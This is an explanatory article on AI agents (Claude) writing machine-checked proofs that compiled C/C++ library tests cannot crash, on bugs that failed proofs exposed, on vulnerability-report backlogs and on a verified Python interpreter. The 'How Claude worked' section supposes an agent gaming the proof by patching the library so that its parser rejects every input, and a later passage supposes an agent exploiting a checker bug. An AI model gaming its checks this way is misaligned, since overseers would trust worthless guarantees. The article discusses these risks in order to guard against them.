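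### Code that is not cJSON

Lim and colleagues report that a typical proof is about 600,000 lines of Rocq and that cJSON's core has 4,002 lines of code. If cJSON's proof is of typical length, it has about 150 lines for every line of the library, compared with 23 for seL4. The ratio would be higher if it counted only the lines of code that the test can reach, because code that no run reaches needs no proof. OpenNET does not name its binary of 18,000 instructions, so the binary may belong to another library.

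Dividing by the lines of cJSON is somewhat misleading, because a large part of the proof must concern code that cJSON's developers did not write. The binary is static, so the proof has to cover every instruction that can run from when Linux starts the program until it exits.

The supporting code begins with musl's start-up routines, which run before the test and prepare the memory that the C library will use. Other routines then read the input. The allocator obtains large pieces of memory from Linux and divides them into blocks. It is one of the harder parts to verify because it keeps its lists in the same memory that it manages, so the proof must show that no write to a block can damage those lists. AddressSanitizer adds routines that update its map, and the checks it inserts lengthen the code for each memory access, both in cJSON and in any supporting code compiled the same way.

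Printing numbers takes a lot of code. When cJSON prints 0.1, it calls sprintf, which interprets a small formatting language and can print numbers in many styles. To get every digit right, musl's sprintf splits the number into groups of nine digits and stores them in a long array, where a very small number can take up hundreds of digits. This uses 128-bit floating-point arithmetic, which RISC-V processors generally have no instructions for, so the compiler adds routines that imitate it with ordinary integer instructions. Proving that sprintf never writes outside the array requires a limit on how many digits a number can produce.

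Much of this code is the same in every C binary, so one proof of it could be reused for many libraries. Lim and colleagues list this reuse as one of the improvements the method still needs.

The proofs are not unusually long for machine code. For xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of source code, or 8,725 instructions. That is about 240 lines of proof per line of source and 183 per instruction, while OpenNET's example has 33 per instruction. The xv6 proof needs more because it covers eight processor cores running at once, interrupts and power failures, as well as several application programs that the instruction count leaves out. OpenNET's example is a much simpler single-threaded test that only has to avoid crashing.

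The proof takes 33 lines per instruction because even adding 1 to a register involves several steps. It has to show that the bytes at the instruction's address encode that instruction, that the precondition holds and that the sum does not wrap round, and then describe the new state. Most of this work is routine, and Rocq's users can automate it with tactics, small programs that construct parts of a proof.

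### How Claude worked

The pipeline generates the statement from the compiled test and Theorem's models of RISC-V and Linux, and a Claude agent proves it. Lim and colleagues stress that the library's developers do not have to annotate or change their code. When the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library. The pipeline then compiles the patched version and generates a new statement, which the agent proves.

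Patching creates a problem because the statement contains the program. Kleppmann's argument that nobody needs to trust the model assumes that the model can't change the statement. If Claude may change the library, it can change the statement indirectly. It could make the parser reject every input, for example, which would make the theorem worthless. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit when Claude proved which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every patch. These precautions are sensible, but they make the result depend on the quality of the audit as well as on the checker. The auditors do have far fewer than 600,000 lines to read.

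The agent also has to notice when it is trying to prove something false. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) describes how galling it is to discover this after many hours of work. When a proof gets stuck, the cause may be a bug, but more often it is an invariant that leaves out a necessary fact. To tell which, the agent can try to construct an input that leads to the problematic state. If no such input exists, the reason usually supplies the missing fact.

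The xv6 project shows how much help such agents could still need in 2026. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also used Claude, through Claude Code agents, but they laid out the overall plan in considerable detail and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate layers and specifications. Their prompts contained about three times as much text as their paper. The work took 102 days, including building the framework from scratch. Similarly, Leip describes the x86 project as combining frontier models with expert human guidance.

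The fuzz tests presumably needed less guidance for each proof, because all 239 share the same models and form of statement. An operating system has little such repetition. Its developers have to decide what a file system or a process should guarantee, and the two researchers spent much of their own effort on these decisions.

### What the checker does

Claude writes a script of commands that, for example, split an argument into two cases, apply the rule for lbu or solve an inequality. Rocq runs these commands to build a proof object, which records the full argument and is the proof in the strict sense. Rocq's core program, called the kernel, then checks that every step in this object follows from the rules of logic. If faulty commands build an invalid object, the kernel rejects it. Rocq can also list every assumption a finished theorem rests on, and this list would include any step that Claude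 had merely assumed.

Langley gives two practical reasons why a proof's form matters even though nobody needs to read it. First, someone has to repair the proof after the code changes, and a well-structured proof is easier to repair. Repair is harder for machine code, because a small change to the source can shift the addresses of thousands of instructions. Second, a complicated proof can make the checker use enormous amounts of memory, although the language models he tried avoided this.

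Checking takes a lot of processor time, partly because the proofs are so long. If Rocq needed ten milliseconds per line on average, it would take an hour and forty minutes to check 600,000 lines and about three weeks to check all 180 million. But the time per line varies a great deal. A single line can make Rocq decode an instruction from its bytes, work out the new state from the definitions in the machine model, and compare the result with the state that the next rule requires. A processor adds two 64-bit numbers in less than a nanosecond, but the kernel may need thousands of logical steps for the same addition because it has to justify the result from definitions.

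The formulas that describe the state can also grow quickly. If a proof writes the contents of a register in terms of earlier register values, and expands those values in the same way, the description may double in size every few instructions. Splitting the proof into many small lemmas keeps the formulas short, since each lemma passes on only the facts that later steps need. It also allows several processors to check different functions at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total processor time.

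The kernel is itself a program, and Lim and colleagues include its compiler, operating system and hardware in what one has to trust. Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past a checker this small, which seems right for a human author. An agent that makes a very large number of attempts is more likely to stumble on a bug in the checker, so it would be worth running the most important proofs through a second checker written by other people.

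## cpp-httplib: proving that the stack cannot overflow

A program whose pointers are all correct can still crash if it runs out of stack space for its function calls. The usual cause is recursion, where a function calls itself. In cJSON the danger is fairly easy to rule out, since the parser by default rejects text with more than 1,000 levels of nesting. The proof for cpp-httplib, a C++ library for writing web servers and clients, was harder because the recursion happens inside the C++ standard library, where no line of code limits its depth. Claude had to derive a limit from the shape of a data structure.

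### The call stack

While a function waits for a call to another function to return, a compiled program keeps the waiting function's variables and return address on the stack, a region of memory that fills as functions call each other and empties as they return. On RISC-V, the register sp holds the address where the used part of the stack ends, and the stack grows towards lower addresses. A function that needs 64 bytes of stack, called its frame, begins with `addi sp, sp, -64` and adds the 64 back just before it returns. If 1,000 calls of the function are in progress at once, their frames take up 64,000 bytes.

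The instruction doesn't check whether any stack is left. Linux usually allows a program's main thread 8 MB of stack, and if the thread accesses an address beyond that, Linux kills the program, as it would for a bad pointer. A web server typically handles many users' requests in one process, so a single request that exhausts the stack can disconnect everybody.

A proof of crash freedom has to rule out stack overflow. A proof about C++ source code could easily miss it, because the C++ standard doesn't specify how much stack a program has. A proof about the binary covers it, because a model of the machine treats the stack as a range of addresses, and a program overflows the stack by writing to an address outside that range.

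If a program has no recursion, the most stack it can need is the total size of the frames along its longest chain of calls. A recursive program's chain has no fixed length, so the proof needs a bound on the recursion depth.

### Destroying a map

A web address such as /search?q=tree&page=2 contains two parameters, q and page. cpp-httplib stores parameters in a map, which lets a program look up values by name. The map is a tree of nodes, blocks of memory that each hold one entry and the addresses of up to two child nodes. Names that come before a node's own name in the alphabet go in the branch that starts at its left child, and later names go in the branch that starts at its right child. A lookup starts at the top node, called the root, and moves down one level with each comparison.

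When the server has finished with a request, C++ destroys the map without any explicit instruction in cpp-httplib's source. It uses a function in libc++, the version of the standard library in this binary. The function takes the address of a node, calls itself for the left child and for the right child, and frees the node's memory. If the address is 0, which marks a missing child, the function returns immediately.

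All the calls for one child return before any calls for the other begin, so the stack never holds more than one path down the tree. The largest number of calls in progress at once is the tree's height (the number of nodes on its longest path) plus one, for the call on the missing child at the end of that path.

In a simple search tree, that path can be very long. If the names arrive in alphabetical order, each new node becomes the right child of the previous one, and the tree turns into a chain. Whoever sends the request chooses the order. C++ programmers know the same problem from linked lists. If each element owns the next, destroying the first sets off a recursive call for every element.

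### Why a red-black tree stays shallow

libc++ avoids such chains by storing a map as a red-black tree. Each node has a colour, which has no meaning for the user and serves only to keep the tree in shape. Calling the spot where a child is missing an empty place, the rules are as follows:

- Every node is red or black.
- The root is black.
- A red node has no red child.
- From any given node, all paths down to an empty place contain the same number of black nodes.

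Inserting the names A to G in alphabetical order turns a simple search tree into a chain of seven levels. In the red-black tree, B is the black root, with A (black) on its left and D (red) on its right. D has the black children C and F, and F has the red children E and G. Every path from the root to the bottom contains two black nodes, and the tree has four levels.

The rules guarantee a small height for any number of entries. Let n be the number of nodes, h the height, and b the number of black nodes on each path from the root to an empty place. (By the last rule, b is the same for all of them.)

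Consider a longest path, which has h nodes. It starts with a black node, and every red node on it comes directly after a black one. It therefore has at most as many red nodes as black ones, and so

h ≤ 2b

The tree must also have enough nodes to supply all those black ones. The claim is that any subtree (a node with everything below it) has at least 2<sup>b</sup> − 1 nodes, where b now counts the black nodes on each path down from the top of that subtree. The proof is by induction on the subtree's height. An empty subtree has b = 0 and 0 nodes, and 2<sup>0</sup> − 1 = 0. If the top node is black, the paths below it contain b − 1 black nodes each, so by the induction hypothesis each side has at least 2<sup>b−1</sup> − 1 nodes. Together with the top node this makes at least

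2(2<sup>b−1</sup> − 1) + 1 = 2<sup>b</sup> − 1

If the top node is red, the paths on both sides still contain b black nodes, so the subtree has at least 2(2<sup>b</sup> − 1) + 1 nodes, which is more than enough.

For the whole tree, then, n + 1 ≥ 2<sup>b</sup>. Since b ≥ h/2, it follows that n + 1 ≥ 2<sup>h/2</sup>, and taking logarithms gives

h ≤ 2 log<sub>2</sub>(n + 1)

Doubling the number of entries adds about two levels at most. Real trees are usually shallower than the bound. Dmitri (2026), in *Swapping Jolt's sorted collections to a B+tree*, puts the depth of a red-black tree with 4 million entries at around 22 levels, close to perfect balance, while the bound allows 43. A proof that covers every input has to use the larger figure, but at this size the difference is only 21 frames.

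### How much stack this saves

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Claude's proof. Suppose each entry takes at least 4 bytes of input, as in `a=1&`, and each call of the destroying function takes 64 bytes of stack. An input under 64 MB, or 2<sup>26</sup> bytes, then produces fewer than 2<sup>24</sup> entries, about 16.8 million. So n + 1 is at most 2<sup>24</sup>, and the height is at most 2 × 24 = 48. With the extra call for the empty place, destroying the map takes at most 49 × 64 = 3,136 bytes of stack, plus whatever the routines that release memory need.

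A chain with the same entries would be 16.8 million levels deep and would need 2<sup>24</sup> × 64 = 2<sup>30</sup> bytes (1 GB) of stack, 128 times the usual 8 MB limit. About 131,000 entries would be enough to overflow an 8 MB stack, and they would fit into half a megabyte of input.

A library can avoid the problem by accepting only a few thousand parameters, because then even a chain would fit on the stack. Without such a cap, the proof depends on the tree being balanced. Raising the input limit a thousandfold, to 64 GB, would add only 20 levels, and the proof would work even without a limit. A node in libc++ takes up at least 32 bytes, because it stores its colour and the addresses of its parent and both children. Fewer than 2<sup>59</sup> nodes therefore fit into a 64-bit address space, so a red-black tree can't be more than 118 levels high. At 64 bytes per call, 118 levels take up less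 than 8 KB of stack.

Fuzzing would be a poor way to check any of this. Fuzzers mostly run short inputs, because they can run more of them, and an input of 4,000 bytes would produce at most 1,000 entries. If a mistake in the insertion code let the tree degenerate into a chain, destroying a chain of that length would take about 64 KB of stack. The program would end normally every time, and the only symptom would be slightly slower lookups.

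### From the textbook to the instructions

The height bound is a standard result. Rocq's library has a proof of it for red-black trees defined as mathematical objects, and the theorem doesn't require logarithms, because h ≤ 2b and 2<sup>b</sup> ≤ n + 1 involve only whole numbers. Language models can also prove harder results of this kind. *Work Bounds for Strongly Joinable Balanced Binary Search Trees* (Haucke, 2026) proves in Isabelle how long it takes to form the union, intersection or difference of two sets stored in balanced trees. Haucke used Claude to derive the part about red-black trees.

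Haucke's theorem is about algorithms, where a tree is defined as either empty or a node with two smaller trees, so it can't contain a loop and two branches can't share a node. The compiled cpp-httplib test has only bytes and addresses, and a wrong address could make a node its own descendant. The function that destroys the tree would then follow the loop repeatedly or free the same block twice. Claude therefore had to show that the compiled insertion code of libc++ always leaves a proper tree in memory, and that this tree obeys the colour rules.

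This first requires defining when an address p is the top of a valid subtree. Either p is 0 and the subtree is empty, or a node is stored at p and the addresses in its two child fields are the tops of valid subtrees. Those two subtrees must occupy separate memory and have equal numbers of black nodes on their paths. In the usual 64-bit layout, the node at p is black if the byte at p + 24 is 1.

The insertion code puts a new node in an empty place and colours it red, unless the tree was empty, in which case the node becomes the root and is black. Adding a red node doesn't change the number of black nodes on any path, but its parent may also be red. The code repairs this in a loop. A suitable loop invariant is that all the rules hold, except that the current node and its parent may both be red.

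The next step depends on the colour of the parent's sibling. If the sibling is also red, the code colours it and the parent black, and the grandparent red. Every path through the grandparent continues through exactly one of the two, so its number of black nodes stays the same. The grandparent may now have a red parent, so the loop continues two levels higher. If the grandparent is the root, it stays black, and every path in the tree gains one black node.

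If the sibling is black or missing, the code performs a rotation. The parent moves up into the grandparent's place and becomes black, while the grandparent moves down and becomes red. Sometimes the code must first do another rotation to line up the nodes. After that the colour rules hold again and the repair is finished.

A tree rotation, which textbooks draw as one step, changes up to six addresses in memory one after another. Between the first write and the last, the nodes do not form a valid tree, so a proof has to follow the individual fields through these instructions and show that the nodes form a valid tree again at the end. Textbooks also tend to treat only the case where the parent is a left child, but the compiled code may have separate instructions for the mirror image, and these need a proof too.

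The destroying function can then have a specification in Hoare's notation. Let s be the number of bytes of stack that the routines for releasing memory need:

{the argument is the top of a valid subtree of height k, and at least 64(k + 1) + s bytes of stack are left} destroy {the subtree's memory is free, and sp has its old value}

The function's own frame takes 64 bytes, which leaves at least 64k + s bytes. The children's subtrees have height at most k − 1, and calls for them need at most 64k + s bytes, so they fit. Since the height falls with every call, the same argument shows that the recursion ends.

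Claude could have avoided this argument by patching libc++ to release the nodes in a loop, but the project penalised patches, and the theorem would then have applied to a version of the library that nobody uses. Many Linux programs instead use GCC's standard library, libstdc++, which also stores maps as red-black trees and destroys them partly by recursion. The height bound should hold there too, but someone would have to prove the red-black rules again for libstdc++'s compiled insertion code.

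The specification for cpp-httplib requires only that a test program ends normally, but the proof uses a textbook theorem that bounds the height of a red-black tree, and it must also show that the machine code satisfies the theorem's conditions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that lookups work, because the height bound depends on the colours of the nodes and not on the order of the names.

The proof also applies only to maps stored as red-black trees. In November 2026 Dmitri replaced the red-black trees in Jolt, an implementation of the programming language Clojure, with B+trees, which keep up to 16 entries in a single block. A collection of 4 million entries went from around 22 levels to 5, and peak memory use fell by 40%. If cpp-httplib's developers made a similar change, the fuzz test could stay unchanged, but Claude would have to replace the part of the proof about colours and rotations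 with a new one based on the rules of B+trees.

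## libexpat and other libraries: bugs found by failed proofs

The proof for cpp-httplib succeeded because libc++ keeps its trees shallow. In other libraries, a fact the proof depended on turned out to be false, which meant Claude had found a bug. OpenNET reports that the attempts exposed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, and that Claude prepared fixes for them. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

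### What a stuck proof means

Suppose a program stores a name in a block of 8 bytes, at positions 0 to 7. It checks that the length n of the name is at most 8, copies the n bytes, and then writes a zero byte at position n to mark the end. To show that this last write stays inside the block, Claude would have to prove

n < 8

while the program's check guarantees only

n ≤ 8

The first statement does not follow from the second, because they differ when n = 8, though only then. The proof can therefore be completed only if a name of exactly 8 bytes cannot reach this code.

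If a name can be 8 bytes long, the program writes one byte past the end of the block and AddressSanitizer stops it. The theorem is then false, and any input with an 8-byte name is a counterexample. If every caller already rejects names longer than 7 bytes, the program is safe, and Claude only needs to add n ≤ 7 to the precondition and prove it at each call.

Real cases are harder to settle because the agent may have to trace the troublesome value back to a calculation many functions earlier. A proof can also get stuck because of a mistake in the machine model, so the agent can be sure of a bug only once it has an input that crashes the program.

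A fuzzer would find the 8-byte name within seconds. Proof has the advantage when the bad value is rare, because the step from n ≤ 8 to n < 8 would still fail if only one input in four billion had an 8-byte name.

After each patch, Claude starts a new proof attempt, which may get stuck on another bug further along. Unlike fuzzing and code review, this cycle has an obvious stopping point. Once the checker accepts the proof, no crash remains for the test to find, within the limits of the model and the input size.

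OpenNET's account also mentions logic errors, which is surprising for a method that only looks for crashes. A likely explanation is that safe memory use often depends on correct results. If a function returns the position of a comma and later code reads the byte at that position, the proof must show that the position is within the text. A function that miscounts may fail this requirement even if its own code never accesses the wrong memory.

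### A shared array in libexpat

libexpat is a C library that reads XML, a text format for structured documents. OpenNET's example of a bug from the proof work is CVE-2026-56132, a buffer overflow in this library. (CVE numbers identify vulnerabilities in a public catalogue.)

An XML document can begin with declarations of which elements may contain which others. These declarations group elements with parentheses, which can be nested. While libexpat reads a declaration, it keeps an array with one entry for each open parenthesis. It also stores the array's capacity, and when the array is full, it doubles both the array and the stored capacity.

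The declarations can refer to a second file, which libexpat reads with a second parser. The two parsers share the array, but before the fix each had its own count. MITRE's *CVE-2026-56132* (2026) gives the cause as libexpat mishandling the resizing of this array when parsers shared data.

As an example with small, invented numbers, suppose the first parser has enlarged the array to 8 entries, so its count is 8. The second parser starts with a count of 2. At its third open parenthesis, it doubles its count to 4 and shrinks the shared array to match. When the first parser resumes, its count is still 8, so at the fifth open parenthesis it writes past the end of the array without enlarging it first.

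A proof would need the invariant that no parser's count exceeds the size of the array. The proof would fail where the second parser resizes the array, because resizing can make the invariant false for the first parser. The developers' fix stores the size next to the array, so both parsers use the same number. The invariant is then much easier to prove, because it relates one array to one number and the code always changes them together.

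In Anthropic's public card for the bug, *ANT-2026-X3EB6DN3 · libexpat/libexpat*, Claude attributes the bug to the wrong array. That array has one byte per open parenthesis, but the faulty write was four bytes long, the size of an entry in the shared array. The fix confirms that the shared array was at fault. Claude's mistake did little harm because the report came with a record of the crash, and the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed that the bug was real.

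Claude and Trail of Bits both rated the severity high, while the maintainer rated it medium. The difference may reflect how few applications are exposed, since libexpat reads such outside files only if the application asks it to. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-56132 (GCVE-0-2026-56132)* (2026) includes a 22 June assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA knew of no attacks and did not think attackers could automate them, but rated the possible technical impact as total, its highest level.

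MITRE lists every version before 2.8.2 as affected, which may only mean that nobody has worked out when the bug first appeared. Debian's *CVE-2026-56132* lists a package of version 2.5.0 as vulnerable. That version came out in October 2022, so the bug was at least three years old when Claude found it.

It is unclear whether a proof led Claude to this bug. OpenNET presents it that way, but Anthropic logged the bug on 20 March 2026, seven months before publishing the proofs, and the card mentions only a crash in one of libexpat's fuzz tests. Claude may have found the bug during ordinary scanning and encountered it again during the proof. Either way, fuzzing had missed the bug even though a fuzz test could reach it.

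### A counter that wraps round

Accounts of the project also mention a decompressor in which a counter underflows, but only on a rare input of about 20 MB. An unsigned 8-bit counter, for example, holds values from 0 to 255, and subtracting too much makes it wrap round to the top of that range:

3 − 5 = −2, which the processor stores as −2 + 256 = 254

If the counter records how many bytes are free in a buffer, it now shows 254 when there are none. A check for whether another 100 bytes will fit succeeds, and the program writes them past the end of the buffer. With a 32-bit counter, the same subtraction gives 4,294,967,294. Wrapping is normal behaviour for unsigned numbers in C, and AddressSanitizer does not report it, so the program crashes only later, when it relies on the result.

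An invented decompressor shows why the input may have to be so long. It starts a 32-bit counter at 300,000 and subtracts 1 for every 64-byte block it reads. After 300,000 blocks, or 19.2 million bytes, the counter is 0, and the next block makes it wrap around to 4,294,967,295.

Fuzzers rarely get that far. Two of the most widely used, libFuzzer and AFL++, limit inputs to 1 MB by default. Developers can raise the limit, but long inputs are slow to test. If the decompressor handles 10 MB a second, a fuzzer can try about 43,000 inputs of 20 MB in a day, compared with 864 million inputs of 1,000 bytes. Code coverage also gives the fuzzer little help in finding inputs that bring the counter closer to zero, because the program takes the same branches whether the counter is at 200,000 or 100,000.

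For a proof, it makes no difference how long the counter takes to run out. Let k be the number of blocks read so far. The invariant is

counter = 300,000 − k

and the next subtraction is safe only if k < 300,000. An input just under 64 MB has about a million blocks, so this condition can fail, and it fails first at k = 300,000. This tells the agent how long the input must be. Had the theorem covered only inputs up to 16 MB, k could never have exceeded 262,144, and Claude could have proved the theorem without noticing the bug.

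The reported findings also include bugs in a PDF reader. PDF files pose a different problem for fuzzers because much of their content is compressed. Changing a few bytes at random usually makes a compressed section unreadable, so the reader stops before it runs its font or image code. A proof must cover that code for any data that decompression could produce, including data a fuzzer is unlikely to produce.

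### Could a reviewer have found the same bugs?

A language model might have found many of these bugs with less effort by just reading the code. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, has tried both approaches on C++ code from its execution client, the program that carries out transactions and computes the resulting balances. *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (Backlist, 2026) reports that leading models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when asked to construct Rocq proofs about the same code.

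One reason may be that someone writing a proof has to justify even the harmless-looking lines that a reviewer can skip. Tolmach and Klaus offer a similar explanation, that formalising code forces both people and models to state their assumptions. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a model formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes fixing bugs, some of which occurred only when operations overlapped. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that such a run does not show that the remaining code is correct.

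Category Labs' experience is suggestive at best. Writing a proof makes a model spend far longer on each function than a review normally does, and a review with the same computing budget might have found as many bugs. Also, nobody knows how many bugs the client contained, or therefore what share either method missed. Experiments with planted bugs avoid that problem.

In December, Anthropic published a comparison of four bug-finding methods. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that code review by an agent and informal proof did better than the other two. In informal proof, the model argues in ordinary prose that a program is correct and treats each failure as a possible bug. Anthropic's team asked Claude to prove that Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, keeps its central guarantee that code without the keyword "unsafe" never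 accesses invalid memory. Claude found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it, because of a bug that had been in the compiler for more than seven years.

No checker verified these arguments, and finding bugs did not require one. A wrong step in an informal proof may hide a bug or waste time, but running a counterexample shows whether it is real. A developer who only wants a list of bugs can therefore probably do without Rocq. A formal proof becomes worth the extra work once the search stops finding bugs, because an informal argument that finds none may just contain a mistake.

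### What happened to the patches

It is unknown how many of the proof project's patches maintainers have accepted. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a disclosure dashboard, but these combine all of Claude's findings from proofs and ordinary scanning.

libexpat at least shows how long a single fix can take. Anthropic logged the bug on 20 March, and the maintainer had the report by late May. The fixed version came out on 19 June, and Anthropic published the details on 17 August. Most of the time before the fix passed before the maintainer had the report, while the repair itself took about a month.

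Debian has supplied the fix as a security update for Debian 12 but still lists the package in the original release as vulnerable, so a Debian 12 machine that doesn't receive security updates keeps the bug. Newer editions of Debian contain libexpat 2.8.3, 2.9.0 or 2.10.0, and each of these versions would need its own proof. So would any version in which the maintainer had fixed the bug differently from Claude.

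### The backlog

The proof project's patches join a long queue. Most of it comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find vulnerabilities in important software using its strongest models. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the totals for 22 May, and the dashboard gives those for 2 November.

| Findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
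|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched by the project | 97 | 629 |

The number of patches rose more than sixfold, and the share of reported findings with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%. But reports arrived faster than maintainers could handle them, so the number without a patch tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of the reports in May and only 71% in November. Part of the drop may come from a change in how Anthropic reports findings. By November it had sent 3,225 directly to maintainers, with a warning that some might be false alarms.

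The dashboard's 629 patches are almost three times the 217 fixes that VulnCheck counted in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The two sources have nearly the same number of reports. Poireault lists 4,866 findings reported but not fixed, and adding the 217 fixed ones gives 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's total. The gap is therefore in the fixes, probably because the ledger is out of date. The 442 published vulnerabilities that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic also suggest this, because projects usually publish a vulnerability only once they have a fix.

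The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. In the dashboard's glossary, Anthropic (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of its own findings. VulnCheck also misreads these duplicates, taking them as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the bugs while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic explains that many of the findings it had already reported were duplicates, so some maintainers had presumably read about the same bug twice.

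VulnCheck asked how Anthropic can claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are true positives when so many are duplicates. According to the same glossary, a finding counts as a true positive if the bug is real, even if it is a duplicate or the maintainer declines to fix it. The rate is a reasonable measure of how often Claude reports bugs that don't exist, but maintainers care more about how many reports are worth acting on.

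For curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over networks, that share was low. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports through Glasswing by early November. Of the 34 that VulnCheck covers, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low severity and left 9 for later, so he rejected about three quarters of those he had assessed. One project is a small sample, and some of the rejected reports may describe real bugs that an attacker can't use, but someone still had to read them all.

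Bugs found by failed proofs should be easier for maintainers to handle. If the report includes an input that crashes the program, nobody has to argue about whether the bug exists. Claude's proofs of which inputs a patch affects could also help, because a maintainer could be sure that the program behaves the same on all other inputs and would only have to judge the patch's effect on the affected ones. The maintainer must still decide how urgent the repair is, and a crash that requires a rare 20 MB file may reasonably wait behind several of the 4,500 reports already in the queue.

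## A Python interpreter with seven planted bugs

Each of the 239 theorems about open-source libraries guarantees only that a test program ends normally. In a separate experiment, Claude tried to prove functional correctness for a program it had written itself, an interpreter that runs programs written in part of the Python language. Nearly everyone who runs Python uses CPython, an interpreter written mostly in C. OpenNET reports that Claude wrote its interpreter in Rust and used a tool called Verus to prove that it follows a formal account of CPython's behaviour.

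Such an account needs a rule for every construct in the language. For `and`, for instance, Python evaluates the left side first. If that value counts as false, it becomes the result and Python skips the right side. So `0 and f()` gives 0 without calling `f`. An interpreter that called `f` anyway would still give 0, but the program would behave differently if `f` printed something or deleted a file.

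### How Verus works

Microsoft's *Practical, High-Performance Verification in Rust* explains that programmers write Verus specifications and proofs in Rust itself, so they need not learn another language. They put the precondition and postcondition beside each function. Verus turns the function and its conditions into a logical formula and passes it to an automatic solver, much as Dafny does.

Integer division is a good example because Python and Rust disagree about it. Python rounds down, so −7 // 2 is −4. Rust rounds towards zero, so −7 / 2 is −3. Suppose a function in the interpreter must divide a by b the Python way and return the result q. For positive b, its conditions in simplified notation are:

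requires b > 0

ensures q × b ≤ a < q × b + b

The solver looks for numbers that satisfy the precondition and fit the code but violate the postcondition. If the function uses Rust's division alone, the solver can find a = −7, b = 2 and q = −3, because −6 ≤ −7 is false. Subtracting 1 from q whenever the division leaves a negative remainder fixes the bug. In this example q becomes −4, and −8 ≤ −7 < −6 holds. When the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the function is correct for every a and every positive b.

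Sometimes the solver instead stops without an answer. It handles multiplication of two unknown numbers poorly, so even this small function may need a hint, such as an intermediate claim that the solver can prove first.

The main difference from the proofs about binaries is that Verus works on source code. Rust's compiler also ensures that a piece of data has either one reference that can change it or several that can only read it. Verus can use this rule to avoid much of the work of showing that two blocks of memory don't overlap, which the binary proofs had to show from memory addresses alone.

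In return, users of Verus have to trust more software. Unlike Rocq, Verus normally accepts the solver's result without a proof that a separate checker could examine. As with any proof about source code, users must also trust the compiler. The seven-year-old bug in Rust's compiler that Faisal describes broke the guarantee about references that Verus relies on, though there is no sign that it affected Claude's interpreter.

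### 1.7 million random programs

The team compared the new interpreter with CPython by running more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs through both. OpenNET reports 99.95% agreement, which leaves roughly 850 programs with different results, and attributes all the differences to known edge cases.

It may seem odd to run tests after a proof. The theorem says, roughly, that for every program p in the supported part of Python,

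Interpreter(p) = Specification(p)

The tests compare Interpreter(p) with CPython(p). If the theorem covers a program and the two interpreters still disagree, either the specification differs from CPython or one of the proof's assumptions, such as the correctness of the compiler, is false. So the 99.95% figure mostly measures how well the specification describes CPython.

The figure applies to random programs, which people don't write. An edge case that appears in one of 2,000 short random programs could be far more common in long programs, or might never occur in practice. The percentage is less reassuring than the fact that the differences were already known, since users can at least avoid known differences.

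### The planted bugs

According to accounts of the experiment, the experimenters also tested the method by planting seven bugs. Random testing missed five of them, and the finished proof ruled out all seven.

If a bug changes the result of one random program in m, the chance that N programs all miss it is

(1 − 1/m)<sup>N</sup> ≈ e<sup>−N/m</sup>

With 1.7 million random test programs, a bug that affects one program in 100,000 has practically no chance of going undetected. The chance is 18% for a bug that affects one in a million, and 84% for one in ten million. *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug*, by Anthropic's project partner Theorem Labs, says that the amount of random testing needed to find a bug grows in proportion to the bug's rarity. The company has a technique that uses the program's structure to make that amount grow only logarithmically.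 Random testing is therefore a rather weak baseline to compare with a proof, and a better test generator might have found more of the seven bugs.

Seven bugs are also too few to estimate a rate. If they were a random sample of the mistakes that programmers make, the 95% confidence interval for the share that random testing misses would run from 29% to 96%. They probably weren't a random sample, because the experimenters, or Claude on their behalf, presumably chose them. Depending on how rare the chosen bugs are, testing could miss all seven or none. The experiment does show that this proof excludes some bugs that this amount of random testing misses, since one such bug is enough to establish this.

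The proof's perfect score doesn't need statistical support, because any departure from the specification makes the theorem false. The planted bugs tested whether the specification was detailed enough. If it had required only that the interpreter end normally, a version that computed −7 // 2 as −3 instead of −4 would have passed.

There is better evidence that proved code holds up under testing. The kirancodes.me post about the Lean implementation of zlib describes over 105 million fuzzing runs, none of which found a memory error in the proved code itself. The fuzzing did find the overflow in Lean's runtime and an input that could make the program stop working. According to the passage that jmason.ie (2026) quotes, this second bug was possible because a specification was missing.

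### Where the specification came from

The main theorem about the zlib implementation is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. Correctness is harder to state for a Python interpreter, because Python has no complete formal definition. Andrews and Zhang (2026) observe in *Formalizing CPython* that although Python has a reference manual, in practice "Python" means whatever CPython does. The manual covers normal use but has little on odd cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while being looked up in it.

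Whoever wrote the Rust interpreter's specification therefore had to infer many of the rules from CPython's behaviour. Claude probably wrote both the specification and the interpreter, so one misunderstanding could have ended up in both. For example, if Claude had wrongly assumed that Python's integer division rounds towards zero, both would give −7 // 2 as −3, and Verus would accept the proof. Comparing the interpreter with CPython would expose this mistake quickly, because negative division is common.

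A rare mistake in the specification is more worrying, because the check OpenNET describes is random testing, which had just missed five of the seven planted bugs. The proof shows that the interpreter matches the specification, but the specification could easily still differ from CPython in rare cases.

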